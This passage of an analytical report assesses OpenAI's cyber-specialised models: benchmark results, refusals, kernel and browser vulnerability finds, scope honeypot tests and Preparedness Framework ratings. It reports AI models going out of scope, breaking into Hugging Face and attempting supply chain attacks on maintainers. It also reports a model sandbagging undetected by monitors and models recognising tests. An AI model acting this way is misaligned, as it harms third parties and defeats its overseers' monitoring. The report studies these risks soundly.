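| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

The calculation assumes that both models have the same skill, that GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses nothing and that the refused tasks are of average difficulty. GPT-5.5 would then have attempted a share of tasks equal to its score divided by GPT-5.5-Cyber's. On CyberGym, that share is 81.8 / 85.6, or about 96%. If GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused some tasks, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse more.

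Fewer refusals could plausibly explain the whole gain on CyberGym. With the outside filters off, Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals by the older GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym, which is also 4% of the tasks. The gain on ExploitGym is much harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse about a third of the tasks, and Wang and colleagues reported no such pattern. Even if GPT-5.5 had refused only tasks it could have solved, it would have had to refuse almost 14% of the tasks. The June training therefore probably made the model better at exploitation.

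Part of that improvement may come from persistence. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited. Stopping early lowers s rather than a, because it isn't a refusal. A developer could therefore raise s by training a model to keep trying, even if the model learned no new technique.

Scores on the same test are hard to compare across publications. GPT-5.5 had 120 successes in Wang and colleagues' results, a rate of 13.4% with a two-hour limit, which is about half of what OpenAI reported a month later. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 39.5% in June, although OpenAI found in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was the better of the two. OpenAI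 had switched to a new version of the test environment by November. Only comparisons within one set of results are much help in judging the effect of training.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber against Sol

In August, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on four tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym, which tests the kind of work OpenAI had trained it for. However, the standard version of ExploitGym is made easier by switching off common protections, such as the random placement of code and data in memory. When Wang and colleagues turned these protections back on and repeated the 120 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, the model solved 21.

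GPT-5.6-Cyber also did better than Sol on an internal test of zero-day severity. Each model received the current release of an open-source project and had to find unknown flaws, demonstrate the most damage they could cause and write up the findings. OpenAI graded how severe the flaws were, how good the write-up was and whether the model had judged the severity correctly. Accurate severity ratings help a security team with hundreds of reports decide which flaws to fix first.

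OpenAI attributes the better result to specialised training. But a request to demonstrate the greatest possible damage resembles requests that Sol usually declines, so some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead could come from attempting more of the tasks. There is no separate count of refusals to check this.

On another internal test of vulnerability discovery and report writing, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, though both did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber. The agent received an open-ended request to look for vulnerabilities in a project with at least one known flaw. It earned points for severe and actionable findings, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

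A short report is a defect, even if the model understood the flaw. The software's maintainers have to reproduce the problem and decide how to fix it, and they may know only as much of the model's analysis as the report contains.

Sol also did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers the flaw. V8's protections stay on. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 steps and check each one automatically. The first steps are to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. Later steps are to read and write memory inside V8's heap sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such flaws, and then outside it. The last step is to run code of the attacker's choice.

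ExploitBench limits each run to 300 turns, each a round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a cost limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise slow services. With 300 turns, Sol did best and used fewer tokens. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed. The shorter limit therefore explains part of Sol's lead, but OpenAI did not report that GPT-5.6-Cyber caught up.

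A limit on turns can affect a model's score as much as training does. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 of the ExploitBench tasks. It completed 32.4% of the steps when runs ended as soon as the model stopped, and 53.3% when they had it continue for up to 2,000 turns.

### Why specialisation can cost performance

All of a model's skills depend on the same weights. In an idealised case, general training has found the best possible weights for a mixture of n tasks with losses L₁ to Lₙ and importance w₁ to wₙ. At that point

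w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ + … + wₙ∇Lₙ = 0,

where ∇L is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Any small change that lowers the weighted loss on the first task must then raise the combined weighted loss on the others by about the same amount. Real models never reach such a perfect balance, so a developer can often improve one skill without harming the rest. The June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber improved on all three published tests. But the closer the general model is to that balance, the more likely specialisation is to cost something elsewhere.

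LLM4Decompile showed such a tradeoff on a small scale. Adding unlinked code to the training data improved the model's results on short exercises but worsened them on real-world functions.

The choice of reward can have a similar effect. If training rewards a working exploit and ignores the explanation, nothing in the reward keeps the model's reports thorough. OpenAI has not described its rewards, so this is only a possible cause of GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. A developer could test it by grading the report as well and checking whether reports get longer again.

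GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason longer than Sol and use more tokens. This can help with a difficult exploit that has many constraints to track, but it is a disadvantage if the model uses too many of its turns on checks and alternatives before completing the exploit. Sol used unusually few tokens; OpenAI reported that it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third of the output tokens.

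Length of reasoning may not be the whole explanation. ExploitBench limits the number of turns, and a model can write a great deal in a single turn. In Lee and Brumley's tests, the weaker models often got stuck long before turn 300. GPT-5.6-Cyber may have needed more turns than Sol to reach the same point, or may have been slightly worse at some of the steps. The result at 600 turns suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right.

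### The V8 findings

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search real software for unknown flaws. In V8, it found two flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the heap sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the problem.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-15903, is in the V8 compiler that turns JavaScript into fast machine code. The compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used this number as a position in an array, the compiler could assume the position was valid and leave out the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite other objects' memory. This flaw alone would normally leave the attacker inside the heap sandbox, but the second flaw provided a way to escape it.

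The model also found flaws in products that OpenAI left unnamed while repairs were under way. They include at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database, and more than 400 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in an operating system kernel.

Google's fix is good evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber can find serious flaws in heavily tested software. It is weaker evidence that specialised training was the reason, because OpenAI did not report an equally long search of the same code with Sol. General models can find similar flaws. The GPT-5.6 system card describes tests of Sol by the security company Irregular on current commercial software and hardware, with results including a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database and another in a mobile operating system.

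A customer's account has the same limitation. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to solve problems that older models had failed to solve over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He credited better reasoning about exploits and also welcomed that the model refused less often. But the older models may not have included Sol.

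### What the results leave unknown about binaries

The tests in OpenAI's June and August comparisons mostly involve software with available source code. ExploitGym and ExploitBench also supply compiled programs, and exploitation requires some of the same knowledge as reverse engineering, such as how a program arranges its memory and what its instructions do. But with the source code, the agent can look up much of what an analyst of a stripped binary has to work out.

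A model can therefore improve a lot on these tests without becoming much better with binaries. Suppose a model correctly reconstructs the relevant part of a binary 20% of the time and, when it does, writes a working exploit 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is 6%. If training raises the exploit rate to 45% but doesn't improve reconstruction, overall success rises to only 9%. If the model had the source code and understood it every time, the same training would raise its success rate from 30% to 45%.

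Some of OpenAI's other tests leave out the source code, but they provide little evidence on this question. OpenAI's internal hacking challenges include reverse engineering, but Sol already scored 96.7% on the whole set, so a specialised model has almost no room to improve. In CVE-Bench, which OpenAI also runs without source code, the agent probes web applications over a network and has no binary to read.

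SRE Bench is a more direct comparison, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's one-point lead over Sol there could easily be due to chance. But only the few firmware programs in that test required agents to break into anything, so GPT-5.6-Cyber could still be considerably better at finding and exploiting flaws in a closed product once it understands the code. An analyst who mainly studies malware has little reason to prefer it to Sol unless Sol refuses the work.

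## GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Cyber: exploits, firmware and staying within scope

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, building it on GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger general model than the one behind GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained it to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. It did much better than its predecessors at both, but the headline comparisons are with GPT-5.6 models, so much of the improvement may come from the new base model. In December OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Cyber had reached a new level of skill at finding flaws in firmware, which is more relevant to work on compiled programs.

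OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributes this limit to concern that malicious users could greatly strengthen cyberattacks with the model. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reserves this level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

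### How much came from the base model

On ExploitGym, where a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%. OpenAI had replaced the general model underneath, and it may have changed the security training too. Let B be a general model's score and f the factor by which security training multiplies it. The ratio of the two specialised models' scores is then

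C₆ / C₅.₆ = (B₆ / B₅.₆) × (f₆ / f₅.₆).

The left side is 48.5 / 32.1, or about 1.5. If Astra alone scores 1.5 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the security training helped no more than it had a generation earlier.

Astra's results on other tests make such a gain plausible. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real systems and are grouped by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, a ratio of 2.5. On SRE Bench, with safeguards off, the ratio was 1.6:

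| Measure | GPT-5.6 generation | GPT-6 generation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench, attempts that solved the binary | Sol: 56% | Astra: 88% | General model |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | Sol: 34 of 226 | Astra: 86 of 226 | General model |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | General model, perhaps security training |
| Linux flaws exploited | Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 | General model and security training |

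These ratios don't carry over exactly from one test to another, and they shrink as scores approach 100%. Still, the ExploitGym result can be explained without assuming that the fine-tuning became more effective.

Experts also had Astra look for new flaws in real products. They supervised the work and checked the findings but could not suggest ideas, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them to run code outside its sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The browser build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public version. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. GPT-6 Cyber therefore inherited the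 ability to write such exploits, and fine-tuning could at most make it more reliable, faster or more willing.

Higher scores could also come from memory, because ExploitGym uses known vulnerabilities and a newer general model may have seen more about them during training. OpenAI addressed this with a test made from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as a safeguard against models having seen the answers. Searches for unknown flaws also avoid most of the problem, but their results are harder to compare.

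### The search of the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. A local privilege-escalation flaw in the kernel lets someone who can already run ordinary programs on a computer gain administrator-level control. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated search of the Linux kernel for such flaws. "Scout" and "analyst" agents look for vulnerabilities. Later stages confirm each flaw, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch.

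In one run, the system reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The exploits included at least ten previously unknown techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The other 776 flaws may still be exploitable with more time, different tools or another model.

Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same software around it. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many, but this comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning even less than the one on ExploitGym. Sol is a general model from the previous generation, and it usually declines risky requests about privilege escalation. It may have refused some of the work, although models tend to refuse less in closed test environments. The total also combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so a model that finds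 twice as many flaws and exploits twice the share of them ends up with four times as many exploits.

In OpenAI's August results, GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws that could lead to privilege escalation in an unnamed kernel. If that kernel was Linux and the two searches were similar, a good part of the gap between 166 and 948 already existed between Sol and its specialised variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Running GPT-6 Astra with the same budget and its safeguards off would show how much GPT-6 Cyber's training added.

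The search cost $1.2 million in model use. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts this at roughly $1,280 per exploited vulnerability. Across all 1,724 reproduced flaws, it comes to about $700 each. Neither figure includes the cost of the engineers who built the system or the people who have to deal with its findings.

An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to fix all 948. If the cost were spread evenly over the search, the first exploit would cost little more than a thousand dollars. To get that price, an attacker would need a comparable model and the ability to build a similar system, which is why OpenAI restricts access. Such models and systems are likely to become easier to get.

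Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. If that share applies to the 948, about 630 had not been publicly discussed. The earlier discussion makes the search somewhat less impressive as discovery, especially if the model could draw on it. The flaws are still just as urgent, because attackers can read the same discussions and a working exploit shows which of the many reported bugs need fixing first.

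OpenAI's system generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws. Someone still has to check that each patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and then add it to the kernel. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly, but at two hours per patch, reviewing all of them would take one person about a year of full-time work. Computers then need the updated kernel, but many routers and other devices run old versions of Linux that only their manufacturers can replace.

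### Firefox

GPT-6 Cyber also produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, classified them as high severity. This makes the result more convincing than a score OpenAI gave itself, because Mozilla knows the code and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its flaws. According to Bot Mutiny, Mozilla began fixing the vulnerabilities soon after receiving the reports.

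The model also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than people had thought. Such corrections can be as useful as new discoveries. A development team may leave a bug unfixed for months if it believes the bug only crashes the browser, but would prioritize it given evidence that an attacker could use it to run code.

Linux and Firefox are open source, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well GPT-6 Cyber would do with a stripped binary.

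### Training a model to stay within scope

An agent that looks for weaknesses may find them in systems nobody asked it to test. By August 2026, OpenAI's models had already exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in a serious incident. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved and that it was prioritizing alignment training and testing for later Daybreak models.

Clear instructions don't always keep models within scope. OpenAI describes an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute started on 25 July, in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The institute still identified 19 events in which models went out of scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another developer's models. We can't tell from these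 counts which model was more careful without knowing how many runs each had.

OpenAI tests whether its GPT-6 models stay within scope by using a honeypot, a planted opportunity that the model should leave alone. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the related model GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the test as "Declining to Exploit a Honeypot During Difficult ExploitGym Problems". The difficulty matters because a model that is stuck may be more likely to take a forbidden shortcut than one that can easily write the exploit.

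OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When it added safety prompts, written reminders of how the model should behave, GPT-6 Cyber's rate rose to 100%. If p is the chance of a breach in one run, the expected number in 1,000 runs is 1,000p, and the chance of at least one breach in n independent runs is

P(at least one breach) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

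| Model | Stayed within scope | Breaches expected in 1,000 runs | Runs until a breach is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 94.49% | 55.1 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 99.93% | 0.7 | about 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Cyber with safety prompts | 100% | none observed | unknown |

A small security team that starts a few runs a day could expect a breach within a week using GPT-5.6-Cyber, but might go a year without one using GPT-6 Cyber. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate of 0.7 breaches per 1,000 runs, a large automated search that starts 100,000 runs would still produce about 70.

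The safety prompts may well help, but the test behind the reported 100% was too small to show it. A score of 99.93% requires more than 1,300 runs, since a single breach in a smaller test would have lowered the score further. If there was one breach in 1,400 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from almost zero to about four breaches per 1,000 runs. With no breaches in another 1,400 runs, the true rate could still be about two per 1,000. If the rate stayed at 0.7 per 1,000, the model would still have a 37% chance of completing the second test without a breach.

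The comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the base model or the security training. Socket reports that GPT-6 Astra had an out-of-scope rate of 0% in OpenAI's test before any security fine-tuning. If OpenAI measured both models the same way, most of the gain came from the new base model, and the security training preserved it. That would still be an achievement, because the CyberLLMInstruct models lost most of their safeguards during fine-tuning, and GPT-6 Cyber had to learn to attack systems more willingly while respecting limits on which systems to attack.

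### Breaches the test could miss

Despite its 0% result in OpenAI's test, the same base model, Astra, overstepped its limits in independent simulated tests. It attempted supply chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, against open-source maintainers. An agent may learn to avoid an obvious honeypot without learning that a maintainer's account is equally off limits.

OpenAI made a similar point when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. The card now explains that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should also consider remaining failures, limits on monitoring and evidence that models recognise tests. It also discusses cases where a model reasons about how OpenAI will grade it. If a model stays within scope partly because it suspects a test, it could breach scope more often on real work.

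A test also needs a clear line between allowed and forbidden targets, which real work often lacks. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to examine a router that the analyst owns. The firmware contains the address of the manufacturer's update server, and the agent could learn more about a suspected flaw by probing that server. The analyst doesn't own that server and may have forgotten to mention it. A careful agent would stop and ask before probing it. An agent that treats everything connected to the router as part of the job would attack someone else's computer without breaking any explicit instruction.

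Staying within scope doesn't prevent misuse either, because the user sets the scope. A criminal who steals an approved account can name a victim's network as the authorised target, and a model that stays within scope would still attack it. The training protects third parties from an honest user's agent, but stopping a dishonest user depends on account checks and monitoring.

For the same reason, users shouldn't rely on the model's restraint alone. In August, OpenAI advised customers to state which systems and actions they allow, enforce those limits with technical permissions, and regularly test the boundaries of the isolated environment. If the environment independently stopped 99% of attempted breaches, the expected number of breaches would fall from 0.7 to 0.007 per 1,000 runs. But the two safeguards are not independent, because an agent trained to find flaws in well-protected systems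 is also unusually good at finding them in the environment that contains it. The real benefit could therefore be much smaller.

### GPT-6.2 Cyber and the travel router

At a conference on 8 December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6.2 Cyber had "reached a new level of capability with binary analysis". He said it could find vulnerabilities in device firmware as well as in source code (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launching 'binary scanning service' to help businesses find security flaws*).

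Brockman supported the claim with a demonstration rather than a test score. SRE Bench, the most direct test of binary analysis so far, has little room to show a new level of ability because GPT-6 Astra already solves most of it. A more useful test would compare GPT-6.2 Cyber with GPT-6.2 Astra, the general model of the same generation, on real firmware from many manufacturers, with safeguards off for both. Testers would count confirmed flaws and false alarms.

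For the demonstration, Brockman asked GPT-6.2 Cyber whether it could "break into" a travel router he owned and find and exploit a vulnerability. The model succeeded within hours. He then asked whether it could fix the problem. The model downloaded the router's firmware to his laptop over a wireless connection, which required "no password, no authentication". It patched the firmware and uploaded the changed version. The router's screen now displays "secured by GPT".

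The demonstration combines attack and hardening in one session, but an intruder would need only the attack. The model's permission to do this work may have mattered as much as its skill, because a general model might well decline a request to break into a router, even from the router's owner.

The repair was probably easier because the router accepted altered firmware, a weakness Jänich and colleagues had observed in many cheap devices. A router that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer would have been safer from intruders, but it would have rejected Brockman's patch. The owner of such a router cannot install the repair, but can still use the model's findings to switch off a vulnerable function or complain to the manufacturer.

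One router is weak evidence of a new level of skill. Brockman chose the device, and nobody knows how many other devices the model would have failed on or whether Astra would have managed this one. The message on the screen proves that the changed firmware runs, but not that the patch works. Testing the patch would require repeating the original attack, trying variations of it, and checking that the router still performs its ordinary functions. The patch also protects only Brockman's router, and every other router of the same model keeps the flaw until the manufacturer releases a fix and the owners install it.

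### A scanning service for firmware

Brockman also announced that OpenAI plans to start a "binary scanning service" for businesses. OpenAI has begun working with partners, but he did not name them or give a price or launch date. Forlini reports that Brockman said security chiefs "sit up in their seats" when they hear about binary scanning. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest because it is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027. Still, the demand is plausible, since companies depend on many devices whose source code they will never see.

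A service that analyses customers' files could be safer than giving customers the model. Customers would submit a file and receive a report, so OpenAI could keep the permissive model, its tools and its exploits to itself, and customers could not redirect an agent towards another target. The report can still help an attacker, because a precise description of a flaw saves most of the work of finding it. OpenAI would therefore need to decide who may submit which product.

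Confirming findings in firmware will be harder than it was for Linux. Researchers can run many copies of the Linux kernel on ordinary computers and try each exploit. Firmware often works only with a particular chip and the components attached to it, so the service would need either the device itself or an emulator. Without either, it may have to report suspected flaws that it cannot confirm. The false alarms in BinaryAudit show how quickly such reports could waste the customer's time.

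A successful service would also accumulate dangerous information. Suppose it scans 2,000 products and finds three real flaws in each. If manufacturers fix 60% of them within three months, OpenAI would still hold details of 2,400 unrepaired flaws. Anyone who stole those details would learn about the flaws without needing access to the model.

Customers can benefit even when a manufacturer is slow to fix a flaw. A hospital that learns about a flaw in a networked medical device can keep the device off the internet, restrict which computers may connect to it, or make a fix a condition of its next purchase. Manufacturers could also use the service to check components that suppliers deliver without source code before building them into a product.

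## How OpenAI rates the danger of a specialised cyber model

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and its base model "Critical", the higher of its two levels for dangerous cyber skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the levels and the safeguards for each. OpenAI bases the ratings on what a model can do when it refuses almost nothing, so training a variant to refuse less changes which safeguards are left but not its rating.

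### High and Critical

The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Using a model to break into one household's router would cause far less harm than that, and OpenAI handles such cases under its ordinary rules.

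OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The two levels are meant to distinguish models that make existing threats considerably worse from those that create unprecedented ones.

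The framework does not define how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether a system is "hardened". OpenAI has also described the High level in plainer terms that include working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. By that description, the levels differ mainly in how many systems a model can break into and how much help it needs.

Neither definition mentions compiled programs. Reverse engineering counts only as a step towards an exploit or an attack, so a model that could explain any malware sample but couldn't exploit anything would get neither rating. That is reasonable for a measure of danger, but reverse engineering matters more for finding flaws in closed products, because reading the binary is often the bottleneck.

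For a model rated High, OpenAI requires security controls against theft, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI had no Critical model then, and expected to revise the framework before it built one.

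### Why fewer refusals leave the rating unchanged

The framework calls for testing a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". Such a model attempts nearly everything, so its score reflects only its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber's jump from 2% to 95% compliance with OpenAI's risky requests therefore did not affect its rating.

Fewer refusals affect whether OpenAI judges its safeguards adequate. The framework allows three arguments that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: they can't get it to help, monitoring will stop them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it. The first argument is much weaker for a cyber-permissive variant, so OpenAI has to rely on the other two. A general model that declines most dangerous requests can thus have the same rating as a variant that accepts them.

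Under a footnote in the framework, most models fine-tuned from a base model rated below High don't need additional safety measures. This exemption doesn't cover OpenAI's Cyber models, because their base models were already rated High or Critical. Even if a model's rating doesn't rise, a significant change in how OpenAI deploys it can make its earlier safety assessment out of date. Removing refusals is plausibly such a change.

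### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. These were the main decisions that followed:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Rating | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Base model GPT-5.4 rated High | Offered it to vetted customers |
| 7 August | Astra, not yet released | Critical "cannot be ruled out" in substance | Paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules |
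| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High, after a separate evaluation | Offered it to vetted customers |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Released it widely, with safeguards |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Offered it to a small approved group |

OpenAI's High rating covers a very wide range of skill. The company rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High, yet Sol completed more than three times as many SRE Bench tasks as GPT-5.5. A manufacturer can therefore learn little from the rating about how exposed its firmware is.

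According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. OpenAI put the model in isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, added encryption for its weights, and had monitors check its reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent.

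Some of the delay came instead from a security incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI explained on 1 September that it had already paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

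This was less than a complete halt. OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating on 7 August, and it introduced stricter controls at the same time, so it may have considered the framework's condition met. The announcements don't show whether any of the work began before the new standards meant to govern it were in place.

Axios noted that GPT-5.6-Cyber came out days after the Astra announcement. OpenAI released a model that attempted nearly every risky request while holding back one it was training to refuse more. These decisions are consistent if a model's rating depends on its skill and vetting customers makes up for the missing refusals. They would be hard to defend if that vetting failed, because GPT-5.6-Cyber helped customers develop exploits as well as read code.

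### The evidence behind the Critical rating

OpenAI had to replace some of its older tests because its models were scoring nearly full marks. The OpenAI system card for Astra adds SRE Bench, which made binary analysis an explicit part of the evidence. Astra's near-perfect score on SRE Bench showed that a lack of source code would seldom stop it, but most of the programs in that test involved no break-in.

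Exploitation tests gave more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, although recalling published flaws from its training data may have helped. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still gained control far more often than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

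In another test, Astra had to break through software similar to the first layer of OpenAI's own containment systems. It succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol. OpenAI has further barriers around that layer, but the result explains why the company treats development as risky, because a model with such skills could do damage before it is released to customers.

The evidence that Astra can attack "many" hardened systems is weaker. The break-ins that OpenAI's experts supervised covered only one browser and one operating system. In tests by Irregular, the outside security company, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

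On a strict reading, these results don't quite establish that Astra meets the definition. But the framework allows OpenAI to judge all the evidence together, and it treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do. Rating a borderline model Critical was the safer choice because, if the rating was wrong, it would mostly cause delay and inconvenience.

Tests can also underestimate a model that deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being detected by OpenAI's monitors when researchers pushed it to evade them. This doesn't show that Astra did so in the cyber tests, but it makes a low score from a future model less reassuring, especially if OpenAI relies on monitoring the model's reasoning to detect such behaviour.

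### The UK test in December

The strongest outside evidence came three months after Astra's release. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the design had gone through a security review, and nobody had deliberately added a way in. Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

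Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs as 12. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs still leave room for failures: if p is the true success rate, the lowest value compatible with this result at the usual one-sided 95% level satisfies

p¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78.

A model that failed about one time in five could therefore have had the same perfect record. That failure rate would hardly matter to an attacker who could try again for about $50.

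The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore measured what the models could do without interference. A member of the public using Astra would face refusals and monitoring, and a real company might notice an intruder within five hours.

Even so, progress since the spring was rapid. In April, the AI Security Institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that a human expert would take 20 hours to complete the steps.

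The December result gives some support to OpenAI's Critical rating. It fits the part of the definition about carrying out new attacks from a general goal better than the part about zero-day exploits in many systems. It is debatable whether the network counts as "hardened", because active defenders are a large part of many companies' protection. The test also has no separate score for compiled programs.

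The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that frontier models change the risks for every organisation. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the NCSC's advice to reassess resilience now. Neither of the models that prompted this advice was a specialised Cyber variant.

### Judging a skill that serves both sides

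A rating of what a model can do is only part of a dual-use assessment. The effect on security also depends on what attackers and defenders had before, and on what they can do with the results. The framework covers these matters unevenly:

| Question | Place in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| What does the variant add to its base model? | Matters if it might reach a new level or if existing safeguards no longer fit |
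| What does it add to existing tools? | Part of choosing which risks to track; other companies' models also count when OpenAI judges safeguards |
| Do attackers or defenders gain more? | Lists a shift towards attackers as a risk, with no method for weighing the gains |
| How quickly can people repair the flaws it finds? | Considered only in general, when choosing which risks to track |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Covers account bans and limits on access, but not results that users already have |

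It helps to separate the variant's contribution from everything that came before it. Let p be an attacker's chance of success with a given tool, including the chance that a model refuses. Then

p(variant) − p(2021 tools) = [p(variant) − p(base)] + [p(base) − p(open model)] + [p(open model) − p(2021 tools)].

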